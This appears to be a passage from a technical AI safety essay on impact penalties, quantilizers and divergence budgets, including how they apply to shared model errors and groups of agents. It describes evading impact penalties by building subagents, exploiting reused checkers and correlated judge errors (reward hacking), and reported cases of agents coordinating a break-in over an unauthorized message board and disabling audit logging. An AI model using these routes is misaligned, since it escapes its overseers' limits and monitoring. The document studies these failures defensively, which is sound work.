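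Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* describes a robot in a long corridor. The robot earns a reward of 1 when a robot reaches a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, which requires teleporting.

At the start, the robot is two moves from a teleporter, so it could reach the red button in three turns. With γ = 0.99, that ability is worth 0.99³, or 0.970. Moving one step closer would raise this value to 0.980 and incur a penalty of 0.0098. If the designer multiplies the penalty by 1,000, the penalty for that step is 9.8, which far exceeds the largest possible reward. So far the penalty works, because it makes the robot zigzag down the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter. If the walk takes 50 turns, the robot's discounted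 reward is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.61.

Now the robot finds parts for a second robot beside it and needs ten turns to assemble them. During that time, its own fastest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter, so its ability doesn't change and the penalty stays at zero. The second robot then walks to the teleporter and teleports to the blue button, which takes three turns. The reward arrives after 13 turns and is worth 0.88. Meanwhile the first robot does nothing, which is the same as the baseline action, so the penalty is zero by definition, whatever the second robot does.

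*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) generalized the construction. The parent programs the subagent to watch it. If the parent ever starts to pursue an auxiliary goal, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough to leave its prospects unchanged. Otherwise the subagent does whatever else the parent programmed it to do. The penalty depends only on what would happen if the parent pursued an auxiliary goal, which the parent never does.

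Other baselines close part of the loophole. If the comparison simulates several steps of inaction, the subagent can't tell that simulation from the parent's real inactivity, so it has to stay partly restricted. Comparing with a world in which the parent never acted also keeps some restrictions in place. In one of Armstrong's layouts, the parent must avoid coming within eight squares of the red button, so its route takes 28 turns. A subagent can go past the button and finish in nine, so the parent gains by building one if this takes fewer than 19 turns. The rule still stops the subagent from pressing the red button, but no longer stops it from being able to.

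A penalty for losing ability is harder to avoid by delegating. If the parent has to give its own legs to an independent subagent, it can no longer reach the red button, so the penalty applies.

This loophole exists with or without robots, because an impact penalty based on what an agent could do next will miss changes in the world if the agent restricts its own future actions. Replying to Armstrong, Turner called this the main remaining challenge in measuring impact. Another commenter doubted that subagents would usually go unpenalized, because a second capable agent often makes auxiliary goals easier to achieve. Armstrong answered that the penalty fails if the parent can design even one subagent that avoids this effect. It is unclear how hard that would be with many auxiliary goals in a complex world, since the worked examples use one goal in a small grid.

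### When delegation is rare under the base policy

Unlike satisficers, quantilizers have a safeguard against delegating to a maximizer. MIRI argued that a quantilizer will avoid handing over its decisions if doing so would be bizarre under the base policy, even if delegation would raise its expected score.

If the base policy starts a powerful optimizer in one plan out of 10,000, the ratio bound implies that a quantilizer that picks whole plans with q = 0.1 does so in at most one out of 1,000. The bound on expected harm still applies when a plan delegates, because any harm the optimizer does later is a consequence of the plan that started it.

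Splitting one choice into many steps is a loophole if the limit on optimization applies to each step separately. Starting an optimizer might take four steps: opening a programming tool, loading a solver, giving it an objective and running it. If the base policy takes each step one time in ten after taking the previous one, it completes all four one time in 10,000. A 0.1-quantilizer applied at each step can complete all four every time.

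The argument also depends on a base policy that seldom delegates. People already delegate work to route planners, solvers and AI agents. If drivers follow a navigation app on a fifth of their trips, a 0.1-quantilizer can follow it on all of them. If a base policy builds a mild successor in 0.1% of cases and a maximizer in another 0.1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may build the maximizer every time, because the maximizer scores higher. The guarantee still holds in these cases, but it is useful only if the base policy's delegation is very unlikely to do harm.

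### Counting the subagent's choices

Yudkowsky wants an optimizer's measured strength to include the strength of whatever it builds. A system that creates a hard-optimizing AI would then not count as mild, even if creating it took little effort, while one that creates another mild optimizer might still count.

A divergence budget doesn't automatically count the optimization a subagent does. A running subagent behaves the same way whichever policy launched it, so its choices cancel in the log ratio, just as traffic does. In the menu example, launching the planner uses 6.9 nats, and its search through a million plans adds nothing. To count the search, a designer has to treat the planner as part of the system and compare its output with what the base policy would have done itself. If the planner picks the best of a million plans drawn from that policy, the search adds about 12.8 nats.

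That requires a way to recognize subagents. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling towards the button could replace the second robot. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder would do if it decided to turn south, and a robot with fixed programming differs from the boulder only in what determines its path.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids the problem by making the creation of a subagent an explicit action. The agent uses five separate scores in strict order of priority: deferring to humans, preserving access to its off-switch, telling the truth, limiting its impact (with a version of attainable utility preservation) and doing its task. Every subagent must inherit all five. Checking an arbitrary descendant afterwards can't replace this requirement, because Nayebi proved that no program can decide in every case whether an agent will ever misbehave.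 The proof relies on the fact that an agent could be built to misbehave exactly when some other program halts.

A theorem bounds the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step during T rounds, given small errors in its learned scores and planning. As stated, the bound has little practical value. It requires a safety margin larger than 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where B is at least 4.5 times the weight on limiting impact. The smallest margin is always below that weight, so γ has to be below 0.1, which means the agent gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next step. The bound also multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per round. For γ below 0.1, that multiplier is more than a billion after ten rounds.

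Inheritance also covers only the subagents that the system creates through the official action. An agent that writes a script or calls an outside service may have created a subagent that inherits no limit. Even when a subagent does inherit a per-decision limit, the total can still grow, because the limits of parent and child multiply like those of successive decisions, so the two have to share one budget.

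### Measuring effects instead of actions

A limit on outcomes doesn't require anyone to identify the subagent. In the corridor, a designer could cap how much more often any robot enters a teleporter than it would under the base policy. If the base policy never leads to a robot entering one, every finite cap forbids it, whether the first robot walks there or builds something else that does, and however many steps the plan takes.

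The difficulty moves to the world model, which has to predict what the subagent will do. That may be impossible if the subagent plans better than the model does. The state description also has to include whatever the subagent changes. Discounting can hide the effects of a subagent that waits long enough to act. With γ = 0.99, an event 1,000 steps away has only about 0.004% of the weight of an immediate one.

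An effect limit can also become a target for optimization. A system that minimizes its measured impact as hard as it can may find a flaw in the measure. Yudkowsky therefore wants mildness to apply to impact reduction too, so that the system gets its impact reasonably low and then stops searching for ways to lower it.

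## Repeated use of one model when its errors are shared or independent

A delivery firm may use one traffic model for 1,000 routing decisions. If the model shows a flooded road as open, every decision that depends on that road goes wrong in the same way. Whether these shared errors are better or worse than 1,000 unrelated ones depends on what kind of harm the firm wants to avoid.

Suppose each of the 1,000 decisions has a 0.1% chance of failing. The expected number of failures is one, whether or not the failures are correlated, because expected values always add. Correlation also doesn't change the expected harm if each failure adds a fixed amount. The *union bound* holds in both cases too, so the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual chances. Here that sum is 100%, which makes the bound uninformative.

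Correlation changes how the failures bunch together. In the table, decisions in the same group always fail together, and different groups are independent.

| Groups | Decisions per group | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures, if there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

If a single failure would be a catastrophe, fully shared errors are much safer than independent ones, because the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% instead of 63%. But if the firm can survive ten accidents and not eleven, independent errors are safer. They cause more than ten failures about once in 100 million runs, while fully shared errors do so once in 1,000. The same arithmetic applies when 1,000 copies of a system make one decision each.

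These figures assume that each decision's chance of failing stays at 0.1%. An optimizer can raise that chance by favouring actions that the model overrates, and it can gain much more this way when the errors are shared.

### How much error a KL budget can exploit

Let x be the amount by which the proxy overrates an action. Assume that x averages zero under the base policy and is *sub-Gaussian* with parameter σ, meaning that E_b[exp(λx)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. A normal distribution with standard deviation σ meets this condition exactly, and any other distribution that meets it has tails about as thin. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, used earlier to limit the proxy gain under a KL budget, also shows that x averages at most σ√(2K) for a policy within K nats of the base policy. With σ = 1 and a limit of 0.005 nats per decision, the proxy overrates the chosen action by at most 0.1 on average.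 If each decision's error depends only on its own action, the total over 100 decisions averages at most 10.

Now suppose the firm scores all 100 trips at the end of the week with a single calibration setting computed from those same trips. Under the base policy, each trip shifts the setting up or down at random, and the shifts add up to a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The 100 decisions have a combined budget of 0.5 nats, so they can raise the setting's average error to √(2 × 0.5), or 1. All 100 scores include that error, so their total average error is 100.

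For T decisions with a limit of k nats each, the two bounds are

- separate errors: Tσ√(2k)
- one shared error: Tσ√(2kT).

The second is larger by a factor of √T. A policy can reach both bounds here by shifting every trip's push by a tenth of that push's standard deviation, which uses exactly 0.005 nats. If each score used the setting at the time of the trip, early trips would gain less, and the total would be about 50.

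Even partly shared errors can raise the bound substantially. If the errors are jointly normal and every pair has correlation ρ, the bound is √(1 + (T−1)ρ) times the bound for independent errors. In this example, a correlation of 0.1 raises the total from 10 to 33. If the error is fully shared, the designer would have to cut the budget for the whole run from 0.5 nats to 0.005 to hold the total at 10.

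### Learning where the errors are

A system that learns from outcomes can also reuse a checker's error once it has found one. Suppose a checker wrongly approves one faulty plan in 1,000, and always the same ones. If a system submits faulty plans at random 10,000 times, it gets about 10 approvals. A system that makes the same number of submissions but keeps resubmitting the first plan to pass gets about 9,000, because it finds that plan after about 1,000 attempts. If the checker's mistakes were random on each submission, resubmitting an approved plan wouldn't help, and the second system would also get about 10.

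Returning to an earlier choice uses much of a divergence budget only if the base policy seldom repeats itself. People tend to reuse what worked before, so if the base policy imitates them, returning may use almost none of the budget, as it did for the drivers with fixed habits.

The same problem arises in statistics when analysts reuse a test set. A test set is a sample, so it has accidental quirks, and every result reveals something about them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this on random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could be expected to get more than half of new examples right. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both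 sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier that scored over 63% on the test set.

One bound depends on the amount of feedback the analyst receives. After k bits of answers from the test, an analyst can choose among at most 2ᵏ next analyses. If any one analysis fixed in advance has a probability β of giving a misleading result, the analyst's choice has a probability of at most 2ᵏβ. With β at one in a billion, ten yes-or-no answers raise the bound to about one in a million, and thirty make it useless. The bound grows more slowly if the answers are predictable. If at most two of 1,000 answers are failures, there are only about 500,000 possible sequences of answers, and the bound for the same β is about 1 in 2,000.

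Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, gave a bound that depends on how the analyst chooses. An analyst has many estimates, each with a sub-Gaussian error of parameter σ, and reports one of them. The average error of the reported estimate is at most

σ√(2I),

where I is the *mutual information* between the choice and the estimates. It measures, in nats, how much the choice depends on the random errors in the estimates, and it is zero if the analyst chooses before seeing any data.

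This is the KL bound with information in place of divergence, and the proof uses the same inequality. The two quantities are sometimes equal. If an analyst picks at random from the top tenth of many equally good estimates, I is ln 10, the same as the KL divergence of a 0.1-quantilizer. The bound is then 2.15σ, while the true value for normal errors is about 1.75σ. The quantities can differ when a policy changes for reasons unrelated to the model's errors. If the firm moves every van to the ring road because of a new law, its new policy is far from the base policy, but the choice uses no information about the errors and so doesn't exploit them.

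Information adds up over a sequence of queries, as privacy loss does under the budgets described earlier, so Russo and Zou suggest that an analyst set a budget and stop when it runs out. They also showed that adding noise to the answers makes the budget last longer. After t queries to a sample of size n, the error can grow in proportion to σ√(t/n) if the answers are exact, but at most in proportion to σt^(1/4)/√n with suitable noise. For 10,000 queries to a sample of size 10,000, these come to σ and 0.1σ, ignoring constant factors.

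### Trying again until an answer passes

Developers often have a language model produce answers until one passes a check, such as a set of tests for a computer program. Extra attempts make a passing answer more likely, but they can't make the check more accurate.

Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, and suppose the checker accepts right answers with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. An accepted answer is then right with probability

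pτ/(pτ + (1−p)f),

however many attempts the model makes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives this ceiling as part of an exact formula for the success rate. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. On a problem that the model gets right 10% of the time, a single attempt produces an accepted wrong answer 4.5% of the time, and unlimited attempts do so 31% of the time. On a problem that it gets right 1% of the time, the figure rises from 5% to 83%.

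Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested repeated sampling on short programming tasks. They accepted a program if it passed the task's ordinary tests, and counted it as correct if it passed a much more thorough set. When a correct program earned 1 point and an accepted wrong program lost 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared this way, even with no penalty for computation. With a large enough penalty for wrong programs, the best number was zero. Wrong programs became more common among later attempts because the model solved the easy tasks early, leaving the hard ones.

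A majority vote among judges helps only where most of them are right, because it reinforces the verdict most of them already give. Iyengar studied eight language models that judged answers to 500 mathematics problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the overall success rate barely changed. On graduate-level science questions, majority voting reduced the number of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points.

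Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed were more often wrong if they came from a weaker model. Iyengar found that wrong programs passed more often if they came from a stronger model, with rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, both now old models. These findings are compatible because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to catch. A developer who measures a test's error rate on one model may badly underestimate the rate for the next model. For checkers that give a score instead of a pass or fail, the difference between models disappeared when Iyengar reset the pass mark for each one.

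### Errors that different models share

Using several models would solve much of this problem if their mistakes were unrelated, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

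*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2% of the total. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, but the gap is too large to put down to chance.

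Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated. The three models might never all fail on the same question, with exactly two failing on three quarters of the questions and none on the rest. The same error rates and pairwise correlations are also possible if all three fail on a quarter of the questions and exactly one fails on each of the others.

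A common summary for a panel of J judges with average error correlation ρ is its effective size,

J/(1 + (J−1)ρ).

The formula gives the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the panel's. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39, which makes its nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.36 for a panel of 21 judge configurations, equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The result can never exceed 1/ρ, so adding a thousand judges with the same correlation would raise it only to 2.8.

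### Ensembles under optimization pressure

An *ensemble* averages the scores of several judges or reward models, so that an answer can't win by exploiting one member's quirk. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much protection this gives when a system picks the highest-scoring of n candidates. If the judges' errors are sub-Gaussian, the ensemble overrates the winner by at most √(2v ln n) on average, apart from any constant offset that affects all candidates equally. For normal errors with equal variance σ²,

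v = σ²(1/J + ρ(J−1)/J).

The first term shrinks as the ensemble grows, but the second approaches ρσ². With a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce the bound by 23% compared with one judge, and infinitely many reduce it by only 29%.

The amount of disagreement between the judges doesn't show how much error remains. If every judge overrates an answer by one point, their scores are the same as if the answer were one point better and they had rated it accurately. Afrin and Shihab proved that distinguishing these cases requires outside evidence of quality or a further assumption.

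Ensembles still did better in their experiments. When a small model answered school mathematics problems, five judges overrated the selected answer less than a single judge did, and the share of correct selections was 2.8 percentage points higher. No more elaborate way of combining scores clearly beat a plain average at selecting correct answers. The model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so this is a narrow test.

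Training applies more pressure than picking from a few candidates. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found less reward hacking when language models were trained against an ensemble of reward models than against a single one. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately than when they were only fine-tuned separately. But some kinds of hacking persisted because every member made the same mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training against several evaluators gave a smoother reward than training against one, but late in training the ensemble's score still kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell, the same collapse seen with one evaluator.

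*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) also gives a theoretical guarantee for ensembles, but it requires unbiased members. Developers often fine-tune all the members from one base model, which makes a shared bias more likely.

### Choosing a more different model

Combining models from different families, the obvious remedy for shared errors, had mixed results when Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested it in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. In their test, 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true. They used two kinds of simple classifier to read these judgements from the models' internal activity. With the first kind, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second kind, that share rose from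 8.4% to 8.9%.

Their formula explains why. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

Suppose two models each have an error rate of 20%. Reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint error from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers the joint error to 6.8%. So a more accurate second model can reduce joint error more than a more different one. Diversity does help at equal accuracy, as Chen found when comparing ensembles of similar quality, but it doesn't remove shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't fully account for the errors they shared.

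Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. For some pairs of models, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted in their written answers were false. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. These cases are more worrying because they look exactly like agreement on the truth.

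### Fresh data and retirement

Fresh data removes errors that come from chance patterns in one sample. A classifier that scored 63% on a reused test of random labels would score about 50% on a new one. The new data has to be independent of everything the system has learned, and it gives less protection as the system learns from the results. As with retraining a proxy on new labels, fresh data can't correct an error that every sample contains.

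Because the protection wears off, a designer can retire a model or a test after a set amount of use. Dwork and colleagues built such a rule into *Thresholdout*, an algorithm that answers an analyst's questions without giving direct access to the test set. For each question, it compares the results on the training and test sets. If they are close, it returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing new about the test set. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it returns the test result with some noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

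In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. In a second experiment, 20 of the 10,000 attributes did predict the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. Thresholdout limits the number of errors discovered rather than the number of questions asked, so a careful analyst can use one test for a very long time, while an optimizer that keeps finding errors uses it up quickly. The guarantee assumes that the test examples are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, an assumption that fails when a system's actions change the world it operates in.

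The calibration example gives a rough estimate of how much retirement can help. If the firm replaces the setting with a new, independent one after every m trips, the bound on total exploited error becomes Tσ√(2km). With 100 trips and 0.005 nats each, replacing the setting every 25 trips halves the bound from 100 to 50. Replacing it after every trip lowers the bound to 10, the same as for separate errors.

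This works only if the replacements have new errors. Suppose the firm uses four settings for 25 trips each, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the figure Gorbett and colleagues measured within model families. If the errors are jointly normal, the bound is 72 instead of 50. If all four settings have exactly the same error, the bound is 100 again.

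## One budget for many deployments and cooperating agents

A delivery firm might run 20 AI agents, each choosing routes in its own district. Limiting each agent's divergence separately doesn't account for correlations between their choices.

Suppose that under the base policies the agents act independently, with agent i following bᵢ. Let P be the joint distribution of what the optimized agents do, and Pᵢ the distribution of agent i's actions on their own. The joint log ratio splits into two parts:

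ln(P/∏bᵢ) = Σ ln(Pᵢ/bᵢ) + ln(P/∏Pᵢ).

Averaging both sides over P gives

joint KL = Σ KL(Pᵢ ‖ bᵢ) + total correlation.

*Total correlation* is the KL divergence of the group's behavior from that of a hypothetical group in which each agent has the same distribution of behavior but acts independently of the others. It is zero only if the agents are independent. *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Cook, 2025) proves the identity for agents with identical base policies, and the same proof works if the base policies differ. *Planning Not to Talk* (2022) uses total correlation to measure dependence among teammates and relates it to the team's performance when communication fails.

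### Twenty coins

Suppose each of 20 agents makes a yes-or-no choice, and the base policy for each is a fair coin flip. Each optimized agent still chooses yes half the time, but all 20 always agree.

Each agent's own divergence is zero. The group has two possible outcomes, all yes or all no, each with probability 1/2. The base policies give each outcome a probability of 2⁻²⁰, so the log ratio is ln 2¹⁹, or 13.2 nats, all of it total correlation. The agents now agree every time, whereas under the base policies they would agree about once in 524,288 runs (a probability of 2⁻¹⁹). If unanimous agreement causes harm, the harm is certain, but a meter that compares one agent with its own base policy always reads zero.

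Comparing the agents in pairs would expose this pattern but would miss some others. Suppose the agents choose at random, except that the number of yeses is always even. Any 19 of them then behave like independent coin flips, and the rule is detectable only in a record of all 20. The joint divergence is 0.69 nats per round, or 13.9 nats after 20 rounds. By then, an even number of yeses in every round, which has a base probability of about one in a million, has become certain.

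In a large group, even a very weak correlation matters. Suppose 1,000 agents each control a home battery, and each one's power draw is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt. If every pair of agents has a correlation of 0.01, someone comparing two of them would need roughly 40,000 observations to detect it. The total correlation across the group is 3.8 nats. But the standard deviation of the combined draw is 105 kilowatts, compared with 32 if the agents were independent, and the chance of a surge at least 158 kilowatts above average rises from 3 in 10 million to about 7%.

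A meter can detect coordination if it accounts for what each agent knew when it acted. Suppose the first agent flips a coin and tells the other 19 the result, and each of them then chooses with certainty an option that the base policy chooses half the time. That is 0.69 nats each, or 13.2 in total. The meters therefore need access to every message and random number the agents share. Even then, a cap of 1 nat per agent would allow the whole pattern, because only the total is large.

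The sum also depends on how much coordination is normal. If human drivers all follow the same traffic bulletin half the time, agents that always agree would use only 0.69 nats.

### Coordination among real agents

In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, AI agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) cites an independent investigation that found about 1,200 communicating agents, roughly 700 of which took part, and more than 70,000 messages and files. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to train models to distrust instructions other agents send outside approved channels.

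Chidichimo's own experiments test messages that look harmless individually. They measure how strongly a model favours a forbidden action over an alternative, then repeat the measurement with messages removed. A message is necessary if removing it weakens the model's preference for the action, and sufficient if it produces that preference on its own. When two messages make the same point, each is sufficient but not necessary, because removing one leaves the other in place.

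In 1,670 controlled conversations, removing the single most necessary message reduced violations from 93% to 45%, while removing a group of messages the method selected reduced them to 6%. The difference was largest when three messages were interchangeable. In those cases, violations stayed at 99% after a single removal but fell to 10% after a group removal.

Agents also produced this pattern without a script. In a software task that required audit logging to stay on, they turned it off in 503 of 2,400 decisions. Of the 485 violations that qualified for analysis, 61% depended on redundant messages, so a test that examines one message at a time can miss the cause. Removing messages can also prevent good decisions. In recorded rounds of Among Us, a game in which players vote out hidden impostors, removing messages reduced correct votes against an impostor from 92% to 54%.

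*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group, and notes that agents sometimes discuss collusion without carrying it out. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines when it makes sense to treat such a group as one agent with goals of its own. A joint budget can be applied without settling that question, because it adds up divergence for any set of agents, but somebody still has to decide which agents to include.

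### Keeping the best result from many copies

Copies can apply joint pressure without exchanging messages. Suppose 100 copies each search 10 plans and report the best one, and a manager carries out the highest-scoring report, which is the best of 1,000 plans. With continuous scores, each copy's report has a KL divergence of 1.40 nats, while the manager's chosen plan has one of 5.91 nats.

If one plan in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the score and outranks everything else, a single copy finds it about once in 10,000 searches, while the group finds it about once in 100 searches.

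Every further layer of selection multiplies the number of candidates. If 50 firms work this way and customers keep only the best of the 50 results, the plan they keep is the best of 50,000, with a divergence of 9.8 nats. The customers may not think of themselves as part of a search, and no computer has a record of all the candidates. Multiplying is valid only if the candidates are independent. If all 100 copies start from the same random seed and return the same plan, they count as one copy.

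If the firm instead carries out all 100 plans, the bound on expected harm is the same, provided that the harms add up, because 100 plans at up to 10 times the base level of harm have the same total bound as one plan at up to 1,000 times. Discarding 99 good plans to gain a little on the last one is therefore a wasteful use of the same allowance for harm.

### Rare behaviour at scale

More use makes rare failures more likely, even without coordination or selection. If one use in a million fails, 1,000 uses will probably produce no failures, but a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures.

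Developers usually test far fewer queries than users will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests to larger numbers of queries. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model responds with some harmful behaviour, even if it has never done so in a test. They then model how this probability grows among the riskiest queries as the number of queries increases. In their formula, its negative logarithm shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

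For example, suppose the probability threshold is one in 100 million for the riskiest 1% of queries and one in a million for the riskiest 0.1%. The negative natural logarithm falls from 18.4 to 13.8, or 0.75 times its earlier value. Two more tenfold steps at the same ratio bring it to 7.8, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should work about once in 2,400 tries.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast the risk for 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the single riskiest query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query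 was likely to work.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also estimates the risk of each test query and uses the results to predict how likely a deployment is to include a query above a chosen risk level.

This is good evidence that small tests can predict rare failures at a larger scale, but only if the queries keep coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test changes in that distribution or deployments more than a thousand times larger than the test. The distribution would change if agents told each other which requests worked or if users adapted their requests.

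### Fixed shares

A whole-run budget can cover a group of agents if the firm treats everything they do as one run. If the firm allows 10 nats in total for its 20 agents, the simplest rule is to give each agent 0.5 nats.

If the meters count messages and shared random numbers, the chain rule keeps the joint KL divergence within 10 nats. No agent has to wait for permission or can use another's share, but much of the budget may go unused. Suppose each agent makes one choice, scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and only five of the choices matter. With 0.5 nats each, the five agents gain σ each, or 5σ in total. If they could split all 10 nats equally, they would gain 2σ each, or 10σ in total.

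An agent can exceed its share of the budget by registering more agents, each with a new allowance of 0.5 nats. The total budget then grows with the number of agents, as it does when a system delegates to subagents that the designer doesn't count.

Giving an agent its own share of the budget also guarantees little about that agent's outcomes. Suppose 19 agents each let a little extra water into a reservoir, and a twentieth opens the floodgate whenever the level is high, exactly as the base policy would. The twentieth agent's log ratio is always zero, but it opens the gate far more often than normal.

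*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result about privacy in Attribution, an emerging web standard that lets advertisers measure whether an advert led to a purchase without tracking individuals. Each browser kept a separate privacy budget for each advertiser. The paper showed that an advertiser can learn more than its budget permits even if nobody colludes, and that the excess can grow in proportion to the number of other advertisers. This happens because one advertiser's results influence which adverts people see, which changes the data that other advertisers later measure.

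### A central ledger

A firm can instead track all 10 nats in one shared ledger and require every agent to request budget before using it. The ledger then acts as a filter, and agents fall back to the base policy once the budget runs out. The total stays within 10 nats no matter which agents use it, so no agent holds unused budget that another could use.

Agents working at the same time could complicate the accounting. An agent may pause mid-task, learn something from another agent and then continue differently. Privacy researchers call this *concurrent composition*. In *Concurrent Composition for Interactive Differential Privacy with Adaptive Privacy-Loss Parameters*, Haney, Shoemate and colleagues (2023) studied programs that answer a series of questions about private data. An analyst can switch between the programs, start new ones and choose each new program's budget after seeing earlier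 answers. Haney and colleagues proved that every filter or odometer that is valid for single-answer programs remains valid in this setting, under both ordinary differential privacy and Rényi privacy of a fixed order.

The proof for the Rényi version begins with two programs. When the first starts with a budget of ε₁ out of a total of ε, the proof adds a placeholder with the remaining budget, ε − ε₁. The placeholder can later act as any program the analyst chooses within that limit. An earlier theorem about two programs with fixed budgets therefore applies to this pair. Treating the placeholder as a smaller filter and repeating the argument extends the result to any number of programs.

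The argument is simpler for agents under a KL or max-divergence budget. The ledger lists all the agents' actions in the order they happen, along with the messages and random numbers they share, and the rules for a single run apply to this list.

Waiting for the ledger slows every agent down, and a failure of the ledger stops all optimization at once. Worse, one agent can use up the whole budget. In Attribution, a malicious site could redirect a visitor through a chain of fake sites, each drawing on the shared budget. With a total of 8 and a limit of 1 per site, eight fake sites could use up the visitor's budget in a single visit. Honest advertisers would then receive blank reports.

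Tholoniat and colleagues designed Big Bird, a budget manager, to prevent this. It sets one quota for each site that shows adverts and another for each site where people buy things. It also limits how many sites can open new quotas from one user action, such as a click. An attacker can create fake sites for almost nothing but can't easily get real clicks. The table gives the median error in honest advertisers' measurements when attacks were simulated on 30 days of advertising data.

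| Budget | No attack | Attacker chooses fake sites at random | Attacker knows every remaining quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each advertiser | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Shared, no quotas | 5.2% | 48.5% | About 48% |
| Shared, with quotas | 5.2% | 5.5% | 28.6% |

The quotas have to be the right size. Very small ones raised the error to 14% even without an attack, while large ones let the random attacker raise it to about 20%. The web standard's draft has since adopted the design.

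A firm could copy the idea by allowing at most two or three agent budgets for each task a person assigns. An agent that launched a hundred copies of itself would then get no budget beyond that limit.

Agents that share a budget could also signal to each other through its ledger. Tholoniat and colleagues describe a similar case in which several advertisers each take a first measurement and ask a follow-up question only if the result is high. The shared budget is then more likely to run out when the true value is high, so a newcomer who is refused learns something about that value. The joint budget still covers what agents do with such a signal if each agent's recorded history includes the ledger's replies.

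### Reservations with refunds

An agent that runs out of budget halfway through a task may leave the task in a worse state than if it had never started. A ledger can avoid this by letting agents reserve the budget they need before they start.

*Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) presents such a system, PrivateKube, for companies that train many models on private data. PrivateKube extends Kubernetes, widely used software that assigns computing jobs to machines. A job first requests all the privacy budget it might need, and the scheduler grants the whole amount or nothing. Before the job releases a result, it marks the budget it used as consumed, then returns the rest. Consumed budget can't be reused, unlike a processor, which becomes free again when a job ends.

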